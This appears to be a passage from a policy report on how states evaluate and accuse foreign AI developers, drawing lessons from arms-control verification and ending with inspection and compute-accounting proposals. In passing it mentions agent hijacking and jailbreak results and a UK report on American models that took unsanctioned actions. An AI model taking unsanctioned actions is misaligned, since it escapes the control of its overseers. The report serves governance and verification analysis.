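The first statement fits some of the results better than others. On Cybench, a hacking benchmark, GPT-5 scored 73.5 per cent and DeepSeek V3.1 scored 40. On MMLU-Pro, which tests general knowledge, GPT-5 scored 89.8 and DeepSeek V3.1 scored 89. No benchmark can show that relying on foreign AI is shortsighted, because that is a policy judgement. The technical summary says only that DeepSeek's weaknesses "may pose a risk".

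CAISI's later announcements about Kimi K2 Thinking, V4 Pro and Kimi K3 have plain titles and no quotes from politicians, so readers can more easily tell the findings from the political message. Lutnick still posted his own message about Kimi K3 online.

The last two rows show that a state's interests can favor opposite findings. A large gap suited Lutnick, who wanted to promote American companies, while a small one suited the House chairmen, who were arguing for tougher measures against Chinese models. They were discussing different models, and the gap may have narrowed between July and September, so both could have been right. In the foreword to their joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party also cite hacking results from "an American frontier AI developer". This is apparently Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but a reader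 of the foreword would not learn that.

Members of Congress had used CAISI's findings before. In 2025 Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman, hoped that the DeepSeek evaluation would win support for a bill to keep DeepSeek off government devices. The evaluation's results on hijacked agents are good evidence for such a bill, but its claim that DeepSeek cost more is not, because a higher cost doesn't make a model more dangerous to a government computer.

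Readers' motives also affect which findings they believe. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans who fear losing a race with China believe selective evidence that confirms the fear, even though Chinese models have consistently lagged in evaluations. If she is right, one alarming result will spread more widely than five reassuring ones, even when CAISI publishes all six with equal care.

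### The timing of the Kimi K3 reports

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) warned that a cheap model near the frontier threatened American companies' prices and valuations. On 22 July, the White House accused Moonshot of copying an American model, and the joint British and American assessment came out on 23 July.

The assessment could have been timed to calm people down, but there was also a good practical reason to hurry, because Moonshot was about to publish Kimi K3's weights. The hurry made the results less certain. The assessment estimated Kimi K3's overall hacking ability from one benchmark with 41 tasks, but used more than one benchmark for every other model.

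In *Red Lines* (2026), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, urges the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of a major Chinese AI release. A fixed deadline would stop officials from waiting for a politically convenient week. But CAISI and UK AISI took a week to produce a preliminary report on Kimi K3, and three days would leave even less time to repeat a surprising test.

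### The claim that Moonshot copied Fable

The White House's accusation on 22 July concerned distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, wrote that the government had "information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop Kimi K3. NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* quotes him as saying that Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between several routes into American models to avoid detection. No safety commitment described earlier forbids distillation, but an accusation of skipped tests would raise the same problem of proof, because it would also be a claim about what a foreign company did in private.

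*AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that several experts objected to the lack of evidence for the US claims. Others pointed out that a model's output is not copyrighted. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, wrote sarcastically that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since by his dates Fable became public on 1 July and Kimi K3 launched on 15 July. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Braden Hancock, a researcher at the Laude Institute, also thought it would be almost impossible to train such a strong model on Fable so quickly.

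Kratsios's wording covers both the claim that Fable explains Kimi K3's abilities and the claim that Moonshot used Fable at all. The dates are a strong argument against the first claim but a weaker one against the second. Two weeks is far too short to train a model of 2.8 trillion parameters from scratch, but it might be enough to adjust a nearly finished one with some of Fable's answers.

Some evidence also supports the government's side. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, found that Kimi K3 called itself Claude in a significant share of the answers he analysed. In February, Anthropic had accused Moonshot of using fake accounts for more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude. Greenblatt's result could come from those older exchanges, or from the many conversations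 with Claude on the public internet. So it is fairly likely that Moonshot trained on Claude's answers in some form, but much less certain that it used Fable.

In September three American security agencies repeated the claim about Fable and accused five other Chinese companies of distillation. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) gives names and dates, so outsiders can check some of its claims. The agencies write that DeepSeek used a list of American models to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. The list includes GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, months after R1, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out that September. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, or the dates may be wrong. The mismatch suggests that nobody carefully compared the list with the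 release dates, but it does not clear DeepSeek.

The agencies also say that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. In February, according to Fox News, Anthropic said it had no evidence that the Chinese government was directly involved. The two statements do not contradict each other, because a government can be aware of a campaign without being directly involved in it, and the agencies may have learned more by September.

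The accusation suited the White House's policy. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) explains that the distinction between legitimate distillation and theft could let the government act against Chinese companies without broadly restricting open-weight models, which many American businesses use. The accusation also made American technology look responsible for Kimi K3's success.

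American companies have been accused of less for similar conduct. Moon (2026), in *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*, notes that Elon Musk has admitted xAI trained on output from OpenAI's models. The advisory covers only Chinese companies. xAI may have done this on a smaller scale or without fake accounts, but readers would need a report on xAI to compare the cases.

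### China as the reporting state

China's government also publishes accusations with little evidence. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (27 July 2026), a spokesperson for the Chinese ministry dismissed the American claim about Kimi K3 as lacking "any actual evidence". The spokesperson then said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, without naming any of the companies.

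A year earlier, on 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The regulator said unnamed American experts had revealed that Nvidia could track its chips and shut them down remotely. It published no technical evidence, and Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches.

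The regulator had some reason to ask, because American lawmakers had proposed a law that would make exported AI chips report their location. But the proposal concerned future chips, so it was not evidence about the H20. Beijing also had a commercial motive. It wanted companies in China to buy Huawei's chips, and Washington had agreed about two weeks earlier to let Nvidia sell the H20 there again.

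The summons was a demand for an explanation. On 15 September 2025, China's market regulator went further and announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had violated conditions it accepted in 2020 in return for permission to buy Mellanox, an Israeli maker of networking equipment. The regulator did not say which conditions Nvidia had violated or how. The announcement came while American and Chinese officials were holding trade talks in Madrid.

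A foreign reader can do almost nothing with that finding except decide how far to trust the Chinese regulator. CAISI's evaluations are far more useful because even a hostile reader in Beijing can download DeepSeek V4 Pro, run the public benchmarks and check CAISI's figures.

### Publishing only the hits

A government can mislead people by publishing some true results and leaving out others. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a developer broke a promise, or odds of 3 to 7. The government runs one check with a detection rate of 80 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, and announces that the check flagged the developer. The flag multiplies the reader's odds by 80 ÷ 10, or 8, which makes them 24 to 7, a probability of about 77 per cent.

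Now suppose the government runs five independent checks on the same developer and announces any hit as if it were the only check. A guilty developer passes all five with a probability of 0.2^5, so the chance of at least one hit is 99.97 per cent. An honest developer passes all five with a probability of 0.9^5, or 59 per cent, which leaves a 41 per cent chance of at least one false hit. The announcement therefore multiplies the odds by

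(1 − 0.2^5) ÷ (1 − 0.9^5) ≈ 2.44

The government's statement has the same wording as before and is just as true, but it now supports odds of only about 1.05 to 1, a probability of 51 per cent.

The unpublished results would often be enough to settle whether the developer had broken its commitments. If the government published all five checks and only one was a hit, the probability of a breach would be less than 1 per cent, because a developer in breach would hardly ever pass the other four. With two hits the probability would be 23 per cent, and with three it would be 92 per cent.

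What readers can learn from a government's silence also depends on what the government does with its results. The table uses the same 30 per cent starting probability and the same error rates.

| What the government does | Probability of a breach after an accusation | Probability of a breach after silence |
|---|---|---|
| Runs one check and publishes any hit | 77% | 9% |
| Runs five checks and publishes any hit alone | 51% | 0.02% |
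| Runs one check on a friend and publishes one hit in ten | 77% | 28% |
| Runs two checks on a friend and publishes only if both are hits | 96% | 13% |
| Runs no checks | No accusation | 30% |

A government's silence about a developer is almost conclusive evidence of compliance if the government runs five checks and publishes every violation it finds, but it means very little if the government favours the developer and usually hides its violations. Outsiders rarely know which case applies, so they should be slow to treat a missing report as good news. For example, an American developer that CAISI has never criticised in public might have done well in its tests, or CAISI might have agreed to keep the results private.

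Suppose a government runs one check on each of five Chinese developers and publishes only the results that indicate a broken promise. Each accusation still has a 77 per cent chance of being true, because a clean result for Alibaba is not evidence about DeepSeek. But the published results can't show that Chinese developers break their promises more often than American ones. To show that, the government would have to publish the clean results too and run the same checks on American companies.

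### Why an interested report can still be right

An author's wish for a particular answer is not enough reason to dismiss a report. The jailbreak figure in DeepSeek's own technical papers broadly agrees with what CAISI found, though DeepSeek had no wish to help the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI.

Readers can allow for the motive by assuming a higher false-alarm rate. If wanting to find a breach doubles that rate in the first example, from 10 to 20 per cent, the accusation multiplies the odds of a breach by 4 instead of 8, and the resulting probability falls from 77 to 63 per cent. The accusation still makes a breach more likely, but by less.

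A rival government may also look harder for breaches than a friendly one, so a rival that searches a developer's records and finds nothing to publish may provide the best evidence in the developer's favour. CAISI needs nothing from DeepSeek, so it has little to lose by publishing bad results. UK AISI needs OpenAI and Anthropic to send it their next models, which gives it a reason to soften its criticism. Suppose a friendly government runs a gentle check that catches 30 per cent of breaches and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of cases where there is none. If the check finds nothing, the probability of a breach falls from 30 to 24 per cent. If a rival runs the tougher check in the table and reports no breach, the probability falls to 9 per cent.

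Friendly governments don't always withhold damaging findings, though. UK AISI named the American models that took unsanctioned actions in July 2026, even though it relies on their developers for access and the report embarrassed the institute too.

### Making a report easier to believe

A government could answer much of the suspicion by registering its plans in advance. Before a test, CAISI could write down its benchmarks, its rule for choosing reference models and the number of checks it intends to run, then publish a cryptographic hash of the file, which would reveal nothing about the plan. After the test, CAISI would release the file, and anyone could confirm that it matched the hash. If the plan listed five checks and the report contained one, readers would know to ask about the other four. Officials could still choose a biased plan, but readers would be able to see the bias.

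Releasing data lets others find mistakes. CAISI already publishes its scores, error margins and model settings. It could also release PortBench questions after replacing them, so that DeepSeek could check whether they were fair. Kratsios may have been protecting a source when he did not disclose what he knew about Moonshot, but readers still have to judge his claim by the public evidence.

Having another state repeat an evaluation helps more when that state has different interests. UK AISI also compared open-weight models with closed ones on hacking. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that UK AISI placed V4 Pro between GPT-5 (August 2025) and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on 70 narrow tests. CAISI had rated V4 Pro level with GPT-5 across all its subjects, so the British result suggests a somewhat smaller gap on hacking but supports the finding that V4 Pro was behind. Clark co-founded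 Anthropic, but the figures are UK AISI's.

British and American officials work closely together, so their joint assessment of Kimi K3 counts as one test rather than two. If they share a flawed method, they will not find the flaw by comparing results. Separate tests by a laboratory in Singapore or Brazil would add more independent evidence.

A government's admissions are also persuasive when they go against its own interests. CAISI's statement that V4 Pro was cheaper than the comparable American model contradicted an argument its own department had used against DeepSeek, so it is hard to explain as propaganda. As the fourth row of the table shows, a government that is reluctant to publish something will usually want better evidence first. Officials can exploit this by including a harmless concession to make the rest of a report look fair, so readers need to consider whether an admission actually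 harms the government's interests. The one about V4 Pro's price did, because it gave American companies a reason to buy from DeepSeek.

The most convincing check would come from the accused developer's own country. Fangcun, the Beijing company that tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, could run CAISI's public jailbreak tests on the DeepSeek weights that CAISI tested. If Fangcun got similar figures, Chinese officials would find them much harder to dismiss as American politics. If it got different ones, CAISI would have to explain the difference.

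## What arms control shows about one state's findings on another

Outsiders cannot yet tell whether the White House was right about Moonshot and Fable. In arms control, states have made similar accusations, publishing findings about other states on their own authority, and better evidence sometimes arrived later. The well-known cases are too few and too unusual to give a success rate for national findings, but they can show how such findings go wrong and what it takes to correct them.

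### Soviet tests and the 150-kiloton limit

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The US Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990, but from 1976 both governments said they were observing the limit, and no international body checked whether they were. From 1981 to 1990 the United States repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations (van der Vink and Paine, *The Politics of Verification*, 1993).

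The evidence was seismic, since an underground explosion sends out waves like those of an earthquake. American analysts measured the first waves to arrive, called P waves, at stations outside the Soviet Union. They averaged the readings into a magnitude, then converted it into a yield with a formula based on American tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara.

The rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of a P wave's energy, while the old, cold rock under the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, transmits the waves well. A Soviet explosion therefore looked bigger than a Nevada explosion of the same yield. The US government had already seen this effect on its own territory in 1965, when it exploded an 80-kiloton device on an Alaskan island and the formula used for Nevada tests estimated its yield at 300 kilotons.

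In 1977 a scientific panel advising the Air Force's monitoring centre agreed unanimously that the formula needed a correction, but it recommended one about half as large as the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. Some critics of the Soviet Union thought even this smaller correction was a trick. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* complained that tests of apparently 300 kilotons had become legal because the Carter administration changed its assumptions. The suspicion was reasonable, since a government that wants to save a treaty has a motive to find a formula that gives lower estimates. Settling the matter required a measurement that did not depend on P waves.

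Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, estimated yields from Rayleigh waves, which travel along the Earth's surface and are hardly affected by the hot rock deep under Nevada. For 33 Soviet explosions, the uncorrected P-wave formula gave yields three to four times as high as the Rayleigh waves did. They concluded that analysts should subtract about 0.35 from the magnitudes of tests at the Soviet Arctic site and 0.45 from those in Kazakhstan. The US government had chosen a correction of 0.2 in 1977.

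### Working the error

Evernden and Marsh give the Nevada formula for large explosions, where Y is the yield in kilotons and m is the P-wave magnitude:

log₁₀ Y = 1.25m − 4.95

A tenfold increase in yield therefore raises the magnitude by 0.8. If the local rock adds an offset b to the magnitude, the formula adds 1.25b to the logarithm of the yield, so

apparent yield = true yield × 10^(1.25b)

An offset of 0.35 multiplies the estimated yield by 2.74, which makes a legal 150-kiloton test look like one of about 410 kilotons. With the slope of 0.75 that some seismologists use instead of 0.8, the figure is about 440. The official correction of 0.2 removed only part of the error. After that correction, the test would still look like 231 kilotons if the true offset was 0.35, or 308 if it was 0.45.

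Individual readings also scatter at random. American officials described their method as accurate to a factor of two, meaning that 95 per cent of readings of a 150-kiloton test should fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. The table assumes that all of this scatter is random and that the government makes an accusation whenever a reading exceeds 300 kilotons. It shows what happens as more of the offset goes uncorrected.

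| Offset left uncorrected | Typical reading of a 150-kiloton test | False-alarm rate at 150 kilotons | Detection rate at 300 kilotons | Detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | 2.5% | 50% | 20 |
| 0.15 | 231 | 23% | 89% | 3.9 |
| 0.25 | 308 | 53% | 98% | 1.8 |
| 0.35 | 411 | 81% | 99.8% | 1.2 |

The panel's cautious correction made the United States less likely to miss a violation, but it also made each accusation much weaker evidence. A reader who knew which correction the government used could have allowed for this. However, the constants in the official formula were classified, according to *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment.

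More measurements would have reduced only the random error. If the Soviet Union had exploded ten devices of 200 kilotons, the average of ten correctly adjusted readings would probably have fallen between 160 and 250, clearly above the limit. But if it had exploded ten legal devices of 150 kilotons and the formula was still off by 0.25, the average would have been close to 308, and more readings would have made the government more confident in that wrong result.

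### How officials read the uncertainty

About 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had best estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the method. The Office of Technology Assessment reports that the same method put about as many American tests over the limit. We would expect this if both countries tested up to the limit, because about half the estimates of a 150-kiloton test will come out above 150.

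In June 1988 the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency told Congress that the United States called Soviet violations likely because it could not verify compliance beyond reasonable doubt. This reasoning is mistaken. If an instrument cannot distinguish a violation from compliance, its detection rate and false-alarm rate are about equal, so its readings should not change the estimated probability of a violation.

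The accusers also pointed to the pattern of tests. In the years after 1976, the largest explosions in Kazakhstan rose from magnitude 5.8 to 6.2. If the Soviet Union had been testing at the limit at first, the later tests must have exceeded it. But with a correction of 0.45, the Nevada formula gives only about 55 kilotons for magnitude 5.8 and about 173 for magnitude 6.2. The Soviet Union might have started well below the limit and worked up to it, perhaps because it moved its biggest tests from the Arctic to Kazakhstan.

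Evernden and Marsh's estimate of 173 kilotons was still over the 150-kiloton limit. They suspected that small errors in the formula or local differences in the rock explained the excess, and argued that the Soviet Union would gain no technical advantage from an extra 25 kilotons. Lynn Sykes, a seismologist at Columbia University, and his colleagues used a different calculation and got an average of about 150 kilotons for the six largest tests. The two groups' estimates differed by about 25 kilotons, while the accusers' estimates ranged from 260 to 800, according to the Geophysical Institute's *nuclear test detection*.

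Van der Vink and Paine blame politics for the length of the dispute, because the institutions that judged whether the treaty was verifiable opposed further limits on testing. Van der Vink and Paine had interests of their own. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had set up seismic stations in Kazakhstan with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Van der Vink had directed the congressional study, so his agreement with it adds little. Evidence from the Lawrence Livermore laboratory is more credible, because the laboratory designed nuclear weapons and needed tests to do so. In 1987 one of its officials told the Senate that the laboratory's statistical studies found Soviet testing consistent with the 150-kiloton limit.

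### The joint experiment of 1988

President Reagan wanted to measure yields on site with a method called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the one that holds the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and instruments on the surface record how fast it shortens. A bigger explosion drives a faster shock wave, so this speed gives the yield.

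In August and September 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure one of its nuclear tests, first in Nevada and then in Kazakhstan. CORRTEX reportedly measured the American test at 155 to 163 kilotons, over the limit. The State Department declared the test "in conformity" with the treaty. The department was probably right, because CORRTEX was accurate only to a factor of 1.3, and a reading of 163 kilotons could come from a test of 125. TASS, the Soviet news agency, pointed out that Soviet seismologists had measured 140 kilotons from a distance, using the kind of method Washington called unreliable.

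The experiment gave both governments a yield measured beside the explosion, which they could use to check their seismic formulas. The public learned less, because the US government refused to release the yields of five past tests that the Soviet Union had also handed over, apparently even after Moscow agreed to publication. In 1989 a Soviet journal printed the yields of many older tests. A seismic station in Norway had recorded another type of wave from four of the more recent ones, and the estimates from those recordings were all within 30 per cent of the Soviet figures. That supports the seismologists, although four tests is a small sample and the yields came from the accused state.

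In February 1990 the American report to Congress replaced the phrase "likely violation" with a statement that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously that September, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the joint experiments with its ratification in December. Ratification came thirteen years after the Air Force's own panel accepted that the formula was wrong.

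### Biological weapons and yellow rain

In January 1984 President Reagan sent Congress a report that accused the Soviet Union of keeping an offensive biological weapons programme and of helping to make and use toxin weapons in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan. Both would breach the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspectorate. The accusation about the weapons programme was right, but the one about toxin weapons in those three countries still lacks good evidence more than 40 years later.

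The case for the first rested partly on an anthrax outbreak that killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in April 1979. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory there, while the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Some Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, thought the meat explanation was plausible.

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run a research institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described a much larger weapons programme than Western governments had suspected. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Meselson then took a team to Sverdlovsk to find out where the victims had been. In 1994 the team reported that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military site and that animals had died in villages further along the same line, a pattern that bad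 meat would not have produced.

The US government had therefore been right for about ten years before outsiders had strong evidence of it. During that time, someone who relied only on public evidence might reasonably have believed the Soviet account.

The toxin accusation became public in September 1981, when Alexander Haig, the secretary of state, announced that the United States had physical evidence from South-East Asia of fungal poisons. Hmong refugees from Laos had described aircraft releasing a "yellow rain" that made people ill and killed some. An American laboratory had found the poisons in plant material from Cambodia.

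Other scientists examined the yellow spots and found that they consisted largely of pollen. Meselson and Thomas Seeley, a bee specialist, argued that the spots were droppings from wild honeybees, which sometimes defecate in large groups while flying. The researchers were caught in such a shower in Thailand. British and US Army laboratories tested further samples but did not confirm that they contained the poisons, and American officials who reinterviewed witnesses found inconsistencies in their accounts.

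Bee droppings do not explain why people fell ill, and some researchers still think that a chemical attack of some kind took place. The United States has never withdrawn its accusation. Meselson, the accusation's best-known critic, had been wrong about Sverdlovsk, so believing the same side on both questions would not have worked.

### Iraq

In 2002 and early 2003 the American and British governments claimed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and American intelligence judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the secretary of state, presented intercepted conversations, satellite images and informants' reports to the UN Security Council. He described mobile laboratories for making biological weapons, relying largely on an Iraqi defector in Germany code-named Curveball. American intelligence officers had not been able to question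 Curveball properly, and he later admitted lying.

UN inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, reported that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme, and that documents about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were forgeries. Hans Blix, who led the inspectors for chemical and biological weapons, reported that they had found no evidence of the mobile laboratories. He also said that Iraq had not accounted for all its old weapons and that the work would take months more.

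The United States and Britain invaded less than two weeks later. The American-led Iraq Survey Group then searched the country with far better access than any earlier inspector. It concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and had no active nuclear weapons programme. It found only small numbers of old chemical shells.

The missing records Blix reported were a reason for suspicion, because Iraq had hidden weapons before. But a government that destroys weapons without keeping proof leaves the same gap in its records as one that hides them. The American and British governments treated the gap as though Iraq must have hidden weapons. American officials had treated their uncertainty about the yields of Soviet nuclear tests in much the same way.

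### The alleged Chinese test of 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted an explosive nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said China had hidden its tests by decoupling, or setting off the device in an underground cavity to muffle the shock. China denied the accusation.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network of sensors, but it cannot send inspectors because the treaty has never entered into force. Its head, Robert Floyd, responded that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time. Later in February another State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, said that a magnitude 2.75 tremor recorded by a station in Kazakhstan looked like an explosion. The CTBTO then confirmed that the station had recorded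 two very small events 12 seconds apart. It said that they were far below the roughly 500 tonnes of TNT at which its network can detect a nuclear test, and that the data alone could not establish their cause.

The tremor's magnitude is weak evidence of its cause, as a rough calculation shows. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, a one-kiloton explosion in solid rock in the Soviet Union would have a magnitude of about 4.0, and a good cavity could make the signal up to 70 times smaller. Magnitude is a logarithmic scale, so the cavity would subtract log₁₀ 70, or 1.85, and leave a magnitude of about 2.15. A tremor of 2.75 lies between these figures. It could be a nuclear explosion of roughly a kiloton in a less effective cavity, a much smaller explosion in solid rock, or a minor earthquake. The rock at Lop Nor, the Chinese test site, may also behave differently from Soviet rock,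 and the Soviet dispute is a good reason not to trust a formula developed for another site.

The sensor data therefore neither confirmed nor disproved the American claim about China. If the United States has stronger evidence, such as an intercept or an informant, it did not publish that evidence with the accusation. It did give a date, which outsiders could use to check the claim.

### The yearly compliance report

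Most American findings of this kind appear in *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements and Commitments*, a report that Congress requires by 15 April each year. The secretary of state prepares it with the agreement of the director of national intelligence, and consults the defence and energy departments and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Evidence that might expose a source can go into a classified annex.

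The title separates compliance with legal obligations from adherence to political commitments. A report on AI developers would need the same distinction, because the Seoul promises are voluntary, while the EU's AI Act is law.

The report's wording varies with the strength of the case. It may state that a country is in violation, or only that its activities "raise concerns". In the 1980s it also used "likely" and "probable" violations. In April 2020 the report said that Chinese activity at Lop Nor raised concerns about whether China was keeping to the American standard of zero nuclear yield. DiNanno's statement in 2026 was much firmer. The report's phrases do not correspond to published probabilities, so a reader cannot tell whether "likely" means 55 per cent or 90. The report also does not give false-alarm rates for the methods behind its findings.

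Accused states usually deny the finding, complain about the lack of evidence and make accusations of their own. The Soviet Union answered the January 1984 report within days with a list of alleged American violations. When the 2014 report accused Russia of testing a cruise missile with a range forbidden by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, Russia at first said it did not know which missile the Americans meant. After American officials publicly named the 9M729 in late 2017, Russia acknowledged the missile but claimed that its range was just under the 500-kilometre limit. Naming the missile forced Russia to replace a general denial with a specific claim. NATO's members backed the American finding in December 2018, though outsiders still could not measure the range.

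### Applying this to AI developers

The yield dispute is most relevant to outside tests and satellite monitoring, because both use a measurement to estimate something else. Epoch AI estimates computing power from cooling equipment, and CAISI estimates months behind the frontier from benchmark scores. Repeating the measurement will not correct a mistake in the formula used to make the estimate. Publishing the formula lets outsiders find the mistake, and applying the same method to American developers would show how often it flags companies that nobody has accused.

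A promise to limit the size of a training run is the AI commitment that most resembles a limit on nuclear tests. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers training runs reasonable to monitor, partly because a large one can leave evidence before the developer has finished the model. He also warns that politicians decide how much uncertainty to accept. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from seismology. Opponents of an AI agreement could likewise treat every imaginable way of cheating as proof that nobody can verify it.

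A skipped safety evaluation is harder to find than any of these activities. A nuclear test shakes seismometers thousands of kilometres away, so Sykes could check his government's claims from New York. Skipping an evaluation produces no such signal. The Soviet biological programme is a closer comparison, because it was hidden in laboratories that could also have been doing legal work, and a defector did much to expose it. Even in that case, the leak at Sverdlovsk left victims whose addresses investigators could map. If a developer skips its evaluations and the model causes no visible harm, there may be nothing comparable to investigate.

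Governments could still borrow the idea of a joint experiment. A cooperative developer could give outside testers several versions of a model, some put through the full programme of safety tests and fixes and some not, without saying which were which. The testers would try to identify the versions that had not been through the programme. Their results would give measured detection and false-alarm rates, which governments now have to guess.

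Those rates might not apply to a developer that trains its models differently, just as the Nevada formula did not apply in Kazakhstan. To use them on DeepSeek, a government would need DeepSeek to take part in a similar experiment. The government would also have far fewer cases to work with. The Soviet Union carried out more than 200 tests during the yield dispute, while most AI companies release only a few frontier models a year.

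## What an international body would add

DeepSeek could hardly take part in such an experiment without Beijing's approval, and Beijing would probably want American companies to take part too. An international body would make that kind of bargain permanent. Member states would agree on common rules, and inspectors would have the right to check whether developers in every member state followed them. Evidence about how such a body would work comes from arms control, written proposals and a few small trials.

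Most of the proposals concern a future treaty that limits how much computing a state may use to train models. Many of the same tools would help verify promises that developers have already made, such as testing a model before release. According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors have to confirm both that what a state declares about its AI computing is true and within the rules, and that the state is not doing anything large in secret.

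| Tool | What it lets inspectors do that a lone government cannot | Ready now? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Learn which training runs and models exist, including unreleased ones | Yes | Paperwork and some loss of secrecy |
| Routine and challenge inspections | Enter a foreign site and examine what is there | Yes, with consent | Inspectors' pay, exposure of secrets |
| Continuous monitoring | Know what happens at a site between visits | Cameras are; network devices are in trials | Equipment and research |
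| Attestation | Know what a chip actually ran | Not against a determined state | Secure chips and research |
| Jointly trusted facility | Test a closed model while both sides keep their secrets | Small demonstrations only | A guarded building and vetted hardware |
| Protected interviews | Question the engineers who did the work | Yes, with consent | Pay, and protection for staff |

### Declarations and inspections

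A declaration is a statement that each member must make in a standard form by a fixed date. For AI, it could list large groups of chips, training runs above an agreed size, and the tests a developer ran on each finished model. A lone government does not know how many models a foreign company has trained, so it cannot tell when the tests for one of them are missing. A complete list of training runs would let members see which models have no reported tests. Members would also have to agree on what counts as a test, which would make phrases like "realistic safety risk baselines" less vague.

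Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute provide a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than people at every mental task, so their limits are strict. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Training runs above 10^22 operations would need approval, and those above 10^24 would be illegal. Training DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which would have exceeded that limit. A body that only checked existing promises could set its threshold much higher, perhaps at the EU's 10^25, and would have far fewer sites to visit.

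Declarations are easy to file but need checking. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. Inspectors could check a random sample instead of every chip. Suppose a site declares 145,000 chips but has secretly removed 1 per cent of them. If inspectors look for 300 randomly chosen serial numbers, the chance that at least one of those chips is missing is 1 − 0.99^300, or 95 per cent. This check cannot find chips that the state never declared.

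Routine inspections cover declared sites, but in a challenge inspection, a member that suspects another of a breach can send inspectors almost anywhere at short notice. The best-known procedure is in the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. A member names a site to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose executive council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection by a three-quarters majority. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land and must let them into the site within 108 hours of their arrival. The state may cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers during the inspection.

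That timetable suits chemical plants, where traces are hard to remove in a few days, but an AI company could alter a test log in a minute. A challenge inspection for AI would therefore work much better if the company's records were already tamper-evident or the inspectors held copies.

### Watching a data centre between visits

Cameras and seals can show that nobody has moved the chips, but not what the chips are doing. Baker and colleagues describe two devices that could help: a network tap, which copies the data passing between chips, and an analog sensor, which measures something physical, such as power use. Engineers could fit versions of both to existing hardware.

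Inspectors could then add up the chip-hours that a site's verified records account for and compare the total with the chip-hours available, a method researchers call compute accounting. A site with 145,000 chips has about 350 million chip-hours in 100 days. If the records account for 90 per cent of that time, the remaining 35 million chip-hours would be enough for a secret run of 5 × 10^25 operations, five times the EU's threshold. To rule out a secret run at the threshold itself, inspectors would have to account for 98 per cent of the site's chip-hours.

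Scher and Thiergart suggest a simpler method for sites that only serve customers. Chips that train a large model together must exchange huge amounts of data, while a chatbot's answers contain very little. Engineers could give a group of 128 chips fast connections to one another but only a slow connection to anything outside the group. The group could still answer questions, but it could not usefully join a large training run. Inspectors would have to check the hardware but not see any code.

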